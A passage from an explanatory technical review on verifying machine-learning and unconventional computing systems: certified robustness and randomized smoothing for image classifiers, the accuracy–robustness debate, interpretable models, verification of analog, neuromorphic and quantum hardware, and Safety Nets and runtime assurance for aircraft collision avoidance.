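| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

An ordinary network of moderate size gets about 95% of these photographs right, and the best large ones get more than 99%. Protection against changes of 2 steps therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Protection against 8 steps lowers it by nearly forty, and even then the proof covers only about a third of the photographs.

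A better verifier could recover only the part of the shortfall that comes from undecided cases. At 2/255, the wide network is robust on somewhere between 60.28% and 74.61% of the photographs, and the narrow one on between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide network could therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is lower. At 8/255, hardly any cases are undecided. A perfect verifier would raise the narrow network's certified accuracy to 36.83% at most, so any substantial improvement has to come from training a different network.

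The proofs also take a lot of computing. Across these four networks and two others, 2,994 of 60,000 checks hit the 1,000-second time limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computing in total. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) lists a cluster with four Nvidia H100 graphics processors per node for its calculations of certified accuracy.

A different design does better at 8/255, where Lipschitz-based methods have been the undisputed leaders, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). These methods build the network so that its scores can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, a single run proves that no allowed change to the input can alter the answer. One such network from 2022, SortNet, certified about 40% of the photographs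 and had a standard accuracy of about 55%. That is a few points better than the networks in the table, but still far below ordinary accuracy.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can give larger networks a different kind of guarantee. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter set out the standard version in 2019. The system adds random noise to each of many copies of a photograph, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to that most common answer, not to the network's answer on a single picture.

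If an attacker alters the photograph slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves slightly too. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues made this exact. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, get the winning answer. Then no alteration smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

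can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The formula is a theorem, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so the system has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If all of 100,000 copies get the same answer, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 0.95. The guarantee is probabilistic because the remaining 0.1% allows for an unusually favourable sample, in which case the certificate could be false. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% with the same sample reduces R only to about 0.91. The extra confidence could be worth having for a camera system that issues 30 certificates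 a second, since a 0.1% error rate would allow nearly two false certificates a minute.

Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works on networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues applied it to a network for full-size ImageNet photographs and certified 49% of the test images for alterations up to 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 brightness values, an alteration of 0.5 changes each value by a third of one step out of 255. On CIFAR-10, an R of 0.95 corresponds to about 4 steps per value, so even a unanimous vote with σ = 0.25 does not prove robustness to changes of 8 steps per value. More noise would extend the range but make the pictures harder to recognise.

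The method also requires running the network thousands of times for each photograph. Researchers are trying to make this practical on small devices. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 85.0% on CIFAR-10 using a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. That figure covers only changes that add up to no more than 0.5 over the whole picture, a much weaker attack than 2 steps on every value.

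### Is the loss of accuracy necessary?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues at MIT argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some tasks force a choice between accuracy and robustness, and they constructed one such task. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak features, each almost pure noise, with a mean shifted slightly from zero towards the class. With 10,000 weak features, each with a mean shifted by 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of their average matches the class 99.9% of the time.

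An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 turns each lean of +0.03 into −0.03, and the average then gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, at +1 or −1, barely moves, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can match both the average's accuracy on ordinary inputs and the strong feature's robustness. In this example, a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ on ordinary inputs has accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so one that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate on attacked ones.

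In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied that real image collections are not like this. They found that any two CIFAR-10 pictures with different labels differ by about 54 steps or more, out of 255, in at least one brightness value. An attacker who changes each picture by up to 8 steps can close only 16 of those steps, so some function labels every picture in the collection correctly even under such an attack. Yang and colleagues blame the observed loss of accuracy on training methods, which do not make the network's output smooth enough or do not carry its robustness over to new pictures.

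Both results are correct because Tsipras and colleagues consider classes that overlap, while Yang and colleagues consider classes that do not. But Yang and colleagues' function depends on distances to pictures whose labels are already known, and its existence does not mean that anyone can learn a good one from 50,000 examples. Giving each new CIFAR-10 picture the label of the closest known one is right less than 40% of the time. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that for some simple tasks, learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an accurate one. A shortage of data could therefore produce a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even where none is inherent.

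Later experiments on robustness to known attacks support Yang and colleagues. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a large network with many artificially generated pictures. It got about 94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs right, and about 74% under a standard set of attacks at 8/255. The certified network in the table gets 57% of ordinary photographs right at the same setting. The two are not strictly comparable, because the 2024 network is much larger and had more data. Even so, most of the lost accuracy seems to come from making robustness provable rather than from robustness itself.

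Whether that loss of accuracy is unavoidable depends on the methods of proof. In 2021 Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness statement about those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. But they had earlier proved that for any continuous function, some ReLU network comes as close to it as desired, and interval arithmetic gives nearly exact bounds for that network. The theorems are compatible because the statement that interval arithmetic cannot prove may depend on the network, while the earlier theorem lets us choose the network to suit the task. Nothing guarantees that training will find such a network, or that it will be of a practical size.

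Linear bounds also have limits. In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues used more than 22 processor-years to compute the best possible bounds that treat each unit separately. These closed little of the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. Baader and colleagues later proved that for simple functions of several inputs, such as the larger of two numbers, no ReLU network makes these bounds always exact. This applies to the example with x₁ and x₂, so rewriting that network cannot make the bounds always exact.

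All these limits apply to bounds computed without splitting. Branch and bound avoids them but takes more time, and none of the theorems establishes how many percentage points of accuracy a provable network must lose. Current methods lose accuracy, but nobody has shown that this loss is permanent.

### Interpretable models for tabular data

For some tasks, engineers may not need a neural network. In her 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that making a model interpretable often doesn't require giving up accuracy. Her claim is strongest for tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as a person's age or blood pressure. She reasons that many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them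 is likely to be simple.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial product with a secret formula, which courts in the United States have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and colleagues found three rules that do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College reported in 2018 that a simple formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions was right about 67% of the time, against about 65% for COMPAS. However, nobody predicts rearrest well, so the data may have contained little for a complex model to learn.

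In 2015 Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that adds up a separate curve for each measurement, plus terms for some pairs of measurements. It was slightly more accurate than the opaque methods they compared it with. The curves showed that the model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Measuring accuracy on held-out records could not have exposed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern.

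The evidence against Rudin comes from broader comparisons. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues tested methods on 45 tabular data sets in 2022 and found that large collections of decision trees generally beat neural networks. A person can't read a model that adds up hundreds of trees either, so this result doesn't support Rudin, though people sometimes cite it that way. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, predicted better than carefully tuned tree collections on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. Opaque models are therefore more accurate on many tables, though often only slightly. An engineer can measure the difference before choosing between them by fitting an opaque model and a readable one to the same data.

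## Do analog, neuromorphic and quantum computers face the same trade-off?

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN proves properties of a neural network's mathematical formula. The proof applies to a real machine only because engineers know how a digital chip represents numbers and trust it to add and multiply them correctly, apart from rounding. They can't take this for granted with analog, neuromorphic and quantum computers, so anyone who wants to verify one has to examine the device first.

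### When does a physical process count as computing?

You can calculate square roots by dropping a stone. A stone dropped from 4 metres falls for 0.90 seconds, and dividing that by 0.45 gives 2, the square root of 4. From 9 metres the fall takes 1.35 seconds, which gives 3. The method works because the time grows with the square root of the height, a law that people have tested thoroughly for stones but that would give wrong answers for a feather.

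Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, define physical computing as "the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract evolution". The user encodes a number as a physical state (a height), lets the process run, and decodes the final state (a time) as the answer. They list four requirements:

- a theory of the device that people have tested in the relevant situations and trust
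- a way to encode inputs and decode outputs
- at least one physical operation that turns input states into output states
- agreement between the decoded result and the result of doing the mathematics directly.

Horsman and colleagues reject some writers' claim that every physical process is a computation. They argue that the claim would be empty, because "computation" would then be just another name for a physical process. Their requirements for computation exclude a stone lying on the floor, since nobody has encoded anything in it.

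An engineer also has to verify the encoding. A circuit that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if high means 1, but OR if high means 0.

A computation differs from an experiment in how it uses the theory of the device. A scientist running an experiment uses the theory to predict what the object will do, then checks whether it does. Someone running a computation relies on the device for the answer instead of working it out, which makes sense only if the theory has already been tested successfully. Thompson's evolved circuit had a clear encoding but no tested theory, so he had little basis for predicting what it would do at temperatures he had not tried.

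### What analog networks save

Analog networks have a theory behind them. In one common design, each weight is the electrical conductance of a tiny memory cell. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, so the cell multiplies, and joining the wires of many cells adds their currents. Because the weights stay in place, this design avoids moving them between memory and processor, which uses much of a digital chip's energy.

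In 2023 Manuel Le Gallo and colleagues at IBM described a 64-core chip of this kind in *Nature Electronics*. It performed 9.76 trillion operations per joule and classified 92.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The same year, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues, also at IBM, reported 12.4 trillion operations per joule in *Nature*, excluding some operations that ran off the chip. Their speech-recognition network got about 9.3% of words wrong, compared with 7.5% for the digital original. Nvidia's H100, a digital graphics processor of the same period, has a rated peak of about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. These figures suggest that analog hardware can add a severalfold gain of its own, far smaller than the thousandfold saving that ECMWF reported for a weather network on conventional chips.

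The drawback is that two chips with the same weights behave differently, because transistors with identical designs come out of the factory slightly different. Engineers call this mismatch. Its effect is largest in circuits that save energy by running transistors below their normal switching voltage. In these circuits, current depends exponentially on voltage, so a mismatch of five thousandths of a volt can change the current by around 15%.

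A network can amplify such errors. The two-unit network from the first section, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), outputs 4 − 3 = 1 when x is 4. If each unit can be off by 5%, one chip might give 4.2 − 2.85 = 1.35 and another 3.8 − 3.15 = 0.65.

### Proving something about every chip at once

Engineers usually study mismatch by simulating a circuit many times with random variations. Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues replace most of this simulation with a proof in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*. In their circuit, a current of 50 nanoamperes (billionths of an ampere) represents the number 1. Currents add where they meet, and a transistor blocks the total if it is negative, which gives ReLU. A current mirror, a circuit that copies a current at a chosen scale, then multiplies the result by a weight. Five digital switches set the size of the weight and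 a sixth sets its sign. At the circuit's 1.2 volts, 50 nanoamperes amounts to 60 nanowatts, but the paper gives no measured energy for a whole network.

The researchers describe mismatch with one extra unknown per unit. If a unit should output h, the real one outputs

h × (1 + αε),

where ε can be anything between −1 and 1. The number α sets the largest relative error for the first layer, whose circuits contain more transistors, and a smaller number β does the same for later layers. To find α and β, they simulated a circuit of just two connected neurons, which took 75 seconds. The values then apply to any network made of the same parts. The user decides how much of the variation to cover, and a range of three standard deviations takes in over 99% of the simulated outputs.

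From there the proof resembles bound propagation for digital networks. One version runs on CORA, a tool that also competes in VNN-COMP, and uses zonotopes, sets defined by a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown between −1 and 1. Unlike intervals, zonotopes preserve the unknowns that several units share, but this version still approximates each ReLU by enclosing it between straight lines. The other version splits units into "on" and "off" cases, which is exact for ReLU but practical only for small networks. Both versions overestimate the effect of mismatch because they apply the worst relative error to the largest possible output.

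A classification counts as proven if the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The researchers tried this on two small networks. One sorted iris flowers into three species and got 69 of 75 test cases right. Using zonotopes, the researchers proved 59 of the 75 answers correct despite mismatch, and with splitting they proved 63. The other network classified handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels and got 87 of 100 right, of which they proved 74 using zonotopes. Simulating the digit network took 45 hours on a server, while either kind of proof took under a second on a home computer.

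The digit network has only 20 units, and the researchers compared their bounds with circuit simulations, not with manufactured chips. Their model also leaves out temperature and ageing. The proof covers a chip only if every unit stays within three standard deviations, which is less likely in larger networks. If each unit does so 99.7% of the time, independently of the others, about 5% of chips with 20 units have at least one unit outside the range. With 300 units, the size of a collision-avoidance network, more than half do. These chips may still work correctly, but to cover them a manufacturer would have to assume a wider range, and so prove fewer answers, or measure chips individually.

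### Spikes and faults in neuromorphic chips

In neuromorphic chips, the timing of the pulses, or spikes, between units also matters. In the common leaky integrate-and-fire design, each arriving spike adds to a stored charge that slowly drains away, and the unit sends out a spike when the charge reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and each spike adds 0.4. Three spikes in quick succession bring the charge to 1.2, and the unit fires. If half the charge drains away between spikes, the charge after each spike goes from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7 and always stays below 0.8, so the unit never fires. The hoped-for energy saving comes from units doing almost nothing when they receive no spikes.

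*Dependability of Alternative Computing Paradigms for Machine Learning* (Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues) describes two ways to turn numbers into spikes. Rate coding represents a number by the frequency of spikes, so losing one spike in a hundred changes the value by about 1%. Time coding represents a number by the delay before a single spike, with larger numbers producing earlier spikes. It needs far fewer spikes, but if a spike is lost, the whole value is lost, and if a spike is late, the value changes.

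Engineers study such failures by fault injection, which means deliberately breaking part of a simulated network, such as a neuron or a connection, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Bolchini and colleagues list questions for such a study, including whether a dead neuron does more harm than a dead connection and whether faults matter more during learning or afterwards, but they report no results. Theofilos Spyrou and colleagues had answered part of this in 2021 for two networks, one that read digits and one that recognised hand gestures. They found that neurons stuck firing continuously did more damage than dead ones. This makes sense, because a stuck neuron sends a false signal to every unit it feeds, while a dead one only removes its own contribution. Training with units randomly switched off made the networks tolerate dead neurons everywhere except in the output layer.

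Fault injection has the usual limits of testing. In a network of 1,000 neurons, there are 1,000 ways for one neuron to fail but 499,500 ways for two to fail. The tester also has to know which faults can occur, which is largely familiar engineering for digital neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi. Other designs store weights in memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Bolchini and colleagues write that memristors vary more from one to the next, have more defects and need fundamentally new test methods.

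Some neuromorphic chips also keep learning while in use. A typical rule strengthens a connection when its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens it when the spike arrives just after. A proof about the weights at delivery therefore gives little assurance about the chip a month later, unless it covers every set of weights the rule could produce.

### Checking a quantum computer by simulation

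Quantum computers have the opposite problem from Thompson's circuit, since physicists have an excellent theory of them but often lack the computing power to calculate what it predicts. The state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, is a list of 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, one for each string of n zeros and ones. A measurement gives just one of these strings, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. A laptop's memory can hold the amplitudes of 30 qubits, but those of 53 qubits would take up about 72 million gigabytes. Some methods avoid storing the whole list, but for hard circuits the computing resources they need still grow exponentially.

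Engineers can check a small quantum computer against a simulation. Large ones are built to run computations that can't be simulated, so this check fails when the machine becomes useful. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, call this a structural weakness of experiments meant to show quantum advantage, which is when a quantum computer does something no conventional computer can do in reasonable time.

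Factoring avoids this problem because its answers are easy to check. If a quantum computer outputs 83 × 97 as the factorization of 8,051, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it, even if the machine is noisy, broken or rigged. But no existing quantum computer can break today's codes by factoring. That would take thousands of error-corrected qubits and billions of operations, according to *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026).

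Experimenters have therefore mostly used random-circuit sampling, which is almost useless but suits noisy machines. The computer runs a random sequence of operations and outputs strings of bits, some of which should appear more often than others. The usual score is

2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the strings produced) − 1.

A perfect quantum computer scores about 1 and a random-number generator about 0. In Google's 2019 experiment, a 53-qubit quantum computer took 200 seconds to do a task that Google estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Other researchers soon cut the estimate to two and a half days, and later groups used conventional computers to produce better samples than the quantum computer in less time.

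Nobody has simulated most of the larger experiments since then, so nobody can compute their scores directly. Experimenters instead run smaller or simplified circuits and extrapolate, or calculate a related quantity that is easier to obtain. Hangleiter calls the result "a proxy of a proxy of the quantum fidelity", where fidelity measures how close the machine's state is to the intended one. The estimated scores are only between 0.05% and 0.2%.

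Hangleiter still thinks these experiments have shown quantum advantage by the standard of evidence that physicists accept elsewhere, though fewer than half of the colleagues he asked agreed. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), the mathematician Gil Kalai, a long-standing sceptic, raises the possibility that conventional calculations used to calibrate the machine or select its data could leak into the samples and improve the score. Extrapolation alone cannot rule this out.

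### A conventional computer tests a quantum one

In 2018 Urmila Mahadev of the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a conventional computer can in principle check any quantum computation by exchanging messages with the quantum computer that performs it. Her protocol relies on the cryptographic assumption that even quantum computers cannot quickly solve learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error.

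A simpler test, which Mahadev published with Zvika Brakerski and others the same year, shows the idea. The verifier chooses a function in which each output comes from exactly two inputs. With a secret key, the verifier can work out both inputs from the output, but nobody without the key can find such a pair. The quantum computer applies the function to a combination of all inputs, then measures the output and reports it. The computer is left with a combination of the two inputs that produce that output, say 011 and 110.

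The verifier now randomly asks the machine either to reveal one of the inputs or to make a different measurement, which yields a string that depends on how the inputs differ. Here they differ in the first and third bits, so the first and third bits of the new string must be equal. The verifier knows both inputs and can check either answer.

A quantum computer can meet either request but not both, because the first measurement destroys the state it would need for the second. A conventional program that could meet either request could also meet both, since anyone could save a copy of its memory after the first report and run it from there twice, once for each request. The cryptographic assumption rules out meeting both, so a machine that keeps passing must be doing something quantum, unless the assumption is false. Mahadev's full protocol uses such functions to make the machine commit to a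 particular quantum state before the verifier tells it which measurement to make.

A secure version of these interactive tests is too large for current quantum computers. In 2023 Daiwei Zhu and colleagues ran such tests on trapped ions, but with functions so small that a conventional computer could break them. In less demanding schemes, the tester hides a secret pattern in the circuit and looks for its effect in the samples. Qiu and colleagues note that the first such scheme failed when someone extracted the secret with a conventional computer.

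### The claims of 2025 and 2026

Google announced a "verifiable" quantum advantage in October 2025 with its Quantum Echoes experiment. The machine runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures how far the disturbance has spread. The result is an average, so a second quantum computer of similar quality should get the same number, whereas random-circuit sampling gives different strings each time. *Quantum Advantage* (2026) reports that each of the largest circuits, which used 65 qubits, took 2.1 hours, compared with an estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer.

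The main objection is again that a better conventional method may turn up. Liu, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics*, found a fast one for typical circuits with the qubits in a line. It is fast because the chaotic spreading of the disturbance, which might seem to make simulation harder, suppresses most of the terms they would otherwise have to calculate. Google's qubits form a two-dimensional grid, a case that Liu and colleagues say remains open. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026), which has a Google author, rules out one leading method for the grid. According to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), the evidence that the problem is hard for conventional computers is also strong. The claim has therefore held up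 so far, but only another quantum computer can check the number.

In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), from IBM and the University of Chicago, tried to certify a single machine's work. They start with a circuit of Clifford gates, a restricted set of operations that conventional computers can simulate easily, and measure how faithfully the machine runs it. Extra check qubits detect many of the errors, and the researchers discard every run in which a check detects one, keeping about one run in 2,600. They then add T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, only where they do not affect the checks. The checks therefore catch the same errors as before, and the fidelity measured on the easy circuit carries over to the hard one, less a small allowance. For 64 qubits and 314 T gates, the easy circuit's fidelity was 0.38, and the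 researchers estimated with 95% confidence that the hard circuit's was at least 0.349.

The certificate assumes that the noise consists of certain kinds of random flips and that T gates add no noise. Martiel and colleagues give reasons for both assumptions and tested the bound on circuits with few enough T gates to check by other means. They acknowledge that the certificate, unlike Mahadev's protocol, requires trusting the device.

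The first circuit, announced on 30 July 2026, had 70 qubits in a line. Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan computed the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37 minutes on 256 graphics processors (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). This undercut the claim that the circuit was too hard to simulate, but it supported the certificate, because the outputs implied a fidelity of about 0.35, consistent with IBM's lower bound of 0.284. Manabe, Gu and Pan then joined the experimenters as co-authors, and the team moved to the 64-qubit circuit, whose qubits were arranged in a ring to block this simulation method.

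Qiu and colleagues simulated that one too. Eight graphics processors produced the same number of samples in 864 seconds, against 870 for the quantum computer, with a certified fidelity of at least 0.908. They attributed their success to the checks. Good checks detect almost everything that happens early in the circuit, so the designers had to put nearly all the T gates near the end, where they add little to the computation needed for simulation. Of the 314 T gates, 278 were in the last ten of 73 layers and only one was in the first 50.

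The experimenters responded with a third circuit that has 35 T gates in its first half, which Qiu and colleagues cannot simulate with their methods. It has 7 checks instead of 12, and its certified fidelity is only 0.162. The designers apparently gave up some verifiability to make the circuit harder to simulate, though Qiu and colleagues warn that two circuits do not establish a general rule. Qiu and colleagues also constructed circuits that can hold any number of T gates without losing certified fidelity, so the trade-off may come from this design rather than from verification itself.

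IBM made a second claim on the same day, with the company Algorithmiq, about simulating an irregular material. IBM (2026) says that the best conventional methods gave conflicting answers, so the team deliberately changed the noise and repeated the calculation on several processors, and the results stayed stable. That is evidence against some kinds of error, but the results would also be stable if all the runs shared a mistake, for example in the correction for noise.

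### Noise, missing models and computing power

Noise interferes least with verification when engineers can bound it, because the proof can then include the noise as one more unknown. This reduces the proof's margin, as with the analog digit reader, where 13 correct answers remained unproven. Quantum noise is harder to account for, because a single error can ruin the whole result. At IBM's typical error rate of 0.18% per two-qubit gate, all 2,336 gates of the 64-qubit circuit would succeed in about 1.5% of runs.

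Proving how a device will behave requires a model of it. Without one, engineers can only test the device, as Thompson did, or restrict its design until a model fits, which means giving up the interactions that Conrad hoped to use.

Even if a quantum computer had no noise, people would lack the computing power to work out its results by other means. The machine would still be programmable in Conrad's sense, since people would choose every operation and know its effect. Large conventional calculations also take too long to work out by other means, but people trust them because they have tested the parts and can reason about how the parts combine. They can reason about quantum programs in the same way. In 2023 Yuxiang Peng and colleagues published a proof, checked by the Rocq proof assistant, that an implementation of Shor's factoring algorithm is correct for inputs of any size. The proof required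 no simulation of a large quantum computer, but it assumes that the machine carries out each operation as specified.

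## Can a verified component limit what an unverified one does?

Engineers who cannot prove that a network always behaves well can pair it with a simpler component that they trust. If that component replaces the network's output whenever the output would be wrong or dangerous, the engineers only have to verify that component. Aircraft collision avoidance is the most developed example, because engineers already have a table of the right answers.

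### The ACAS X tables

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successors, the ACAS X family, include ACAS Xa, which also advises climbs and descents, and ACAS Xu, which is for unmanned aircraft and advises turns as well. In April 2026 the American regulator, the FAA, was still finalising its certification standards for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026).

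The designers of ACAS X built a mathematical model of how two aircraft move. A computer used the model to calculate a score for every possible piece of advice in every situation, so nobody wrote the advice by hand. The ACAS X tables hold these scores. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the highest score.

For ACAS Xu, a situation consists of the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and heading, both speeds, the time until the two are closest, and the previous advice. Each of these multiplies the number of entries. A simplified version that fixes both speeds and uses 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings, eight times and five previous pieces of advice has about 2.15 million situations. Allowing ten speeds for each aircraft would multiply that number by 100.

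Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table still exceeded 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned it out by a factor of about 180, and a working system would need at least 4 GiB (about 4.3 gigabytes) of memory. A current flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 megabytes.

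In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed training neural networks to reproduce the tables. This works fairly well because neighbouring situations usually call for the same advice, so the tables are highly compressible. But a network gets some entries wrong, and an error could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid. Verifiers such as Reluplex can prove selected properties of these networks, but those proofs don't show that a network agrees with the whole table.

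### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use a hybrid called a Safety Net to guarantee that the system's advice matches the table. They train a network on the table, run it on every situation the table contains, and store the correct advice for each one it gets wrong. In flight, the system gives the stored advice if the current situation is among these exceptions, and otherwise runs the network.

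The result matches the original table at every entry, however poor the network is, though a worse network requires storing more exceptions. Memorising the examples, which is usually a problem with neural networks, is the whole task here.

The researchers built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems, one horizontal and one vertical. They got better results when they trained the networks only on which advice scored highest, not on the scores themselves. This makes sense, because if two scores are 0.81 and 0.80, a network can estimate both to within 0.02 and still choose the wrong advice.

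| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

By these percentages, there are about 7,500 exceptions in the horizontal system and 810,000 in the vertical one. Both systems fit into 512 megabytes. On an ordinary desktop processor they compute an answer in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on average, and ACAS X requires only one answer per second.

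Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs, but that figure is for a much fuller table than the ones they compressed. A plain list of the best advice, with one byte per situation, would be smaller than the Safety Net for each system, at about 2 MiB for the simplified horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Much of the excess comes from an inefficient storage format, which uses about 280 bytes per exception in the vertical system when 17 would be enough. The researchers estimate that a compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

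It is therefore still unclear whether a Safety Net would fit the real system. Christensen and colleagues divide the ACAS Xu table into parts and put the full range of situations at about 1.2 billion for each part. With 40 parts, that makes 48 billion. If the networks again got 99.65% right, the exceptions would take about 2 GiB even at the compact 13 bytes each, which is four times the memory available. For the exceptions to fit, the networks would have to be wrong on fewer than one situation in about 1,200.

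### Between the grid points

Aircraft are almost never exactly at a point in the table. The original systems interpolate between the scores of the surrounding points, but the Safety Net uses the nearest point. In the horizontal system, the bearings are 9° apart and the two largest distances are 48,000 and 56,000 feet, so an aircraft 51,000 feet away gets the advice for 48,000 feet. The guarantee covers only the advice stored for that point, so the engineers need a separate argument that the advice is also good for the aircraft's actual position.

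An earlier version, published by Mathieu Damour and colleagues in 2021, covered inputs between the points. They divided the possible inputs into 304,000 boxes whose edges followed the table's grid. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table for every input inside it, first with fast approximate bounds and then with Reluplex or a similar solver. If the verifier found no proof, the system stored the table's entry for that box.

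This is a stronger guarantee, but Damour and colleagues gave it for a narrower task, with both speeds fixed and the time to closest approach set to zero. Their networks were also much larger. Christensen and colleagues report that the two best configurations needed 122 and 218 megabytes for the networks, but only 162 and 39 kilobytes for the exceptions. The newer study covers all the listed times for both systems. Checking a point takes only one run of the network, while checking a box requires a proof.

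Both versions need a complete table to serve as the specification, and most tasks that people give to networks have no such table. Christensen and colleagues argue that fully comparing a network with its table satisfies several of the European regulator's proposed objectives for networks. The comparison does not show that the table's advice keeps aircraft apart, because that depends on the model used to compute the scores.

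### Runtime assurance

Engineers without a table of right answers may still be able to state what must never happen, such as hitting the ground. Runtime assurance enforces a rule of this kind while the system operates. *GURU* (2026) traces its standard form, the Simplex architecture, to work by Lui Sha in 2001. In a typical Simplex design, the parts are:

- a primary controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified, such as a neural network
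- a fallback controller, which does something simple and safe, such as braking
- a monitor, which checks whether the system is getting too close to a forbidden state
- a switching rule, which decides which controller's commands reach the machine.

The standards body ASTM published F3269, a standard for this approach in unmanned aircraft. It uses the term "complex functions", which Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies to trained networks. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but the design is meant to keep this from affecting safety. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a second edition of the standard also allows designs that adjust the primary controller's commands without switching it off.

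### Why the switch must come early

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the timing problem with a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but nothing can now prevent the collision. A monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback could still prevent a crash, because waiting for a violation, or for the last moment before one, would be too late.

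Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 metres. If the monitor checks only every tenth of a second, the network could accelerate the car between checks. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would cover 2 metres in that time and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch while the wall is at least 27.8 metres away.

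The general rule is to predict the state each command would lead to and accept the command only if the fallback could recover from there. If the system starts in a recoverable state, it then stays in one, because an accepted command leads to another recoverable state, and after a rejected one the fallback takes over while it can still recover. This argument holds whatever the network does, so engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain or enlarge the network.

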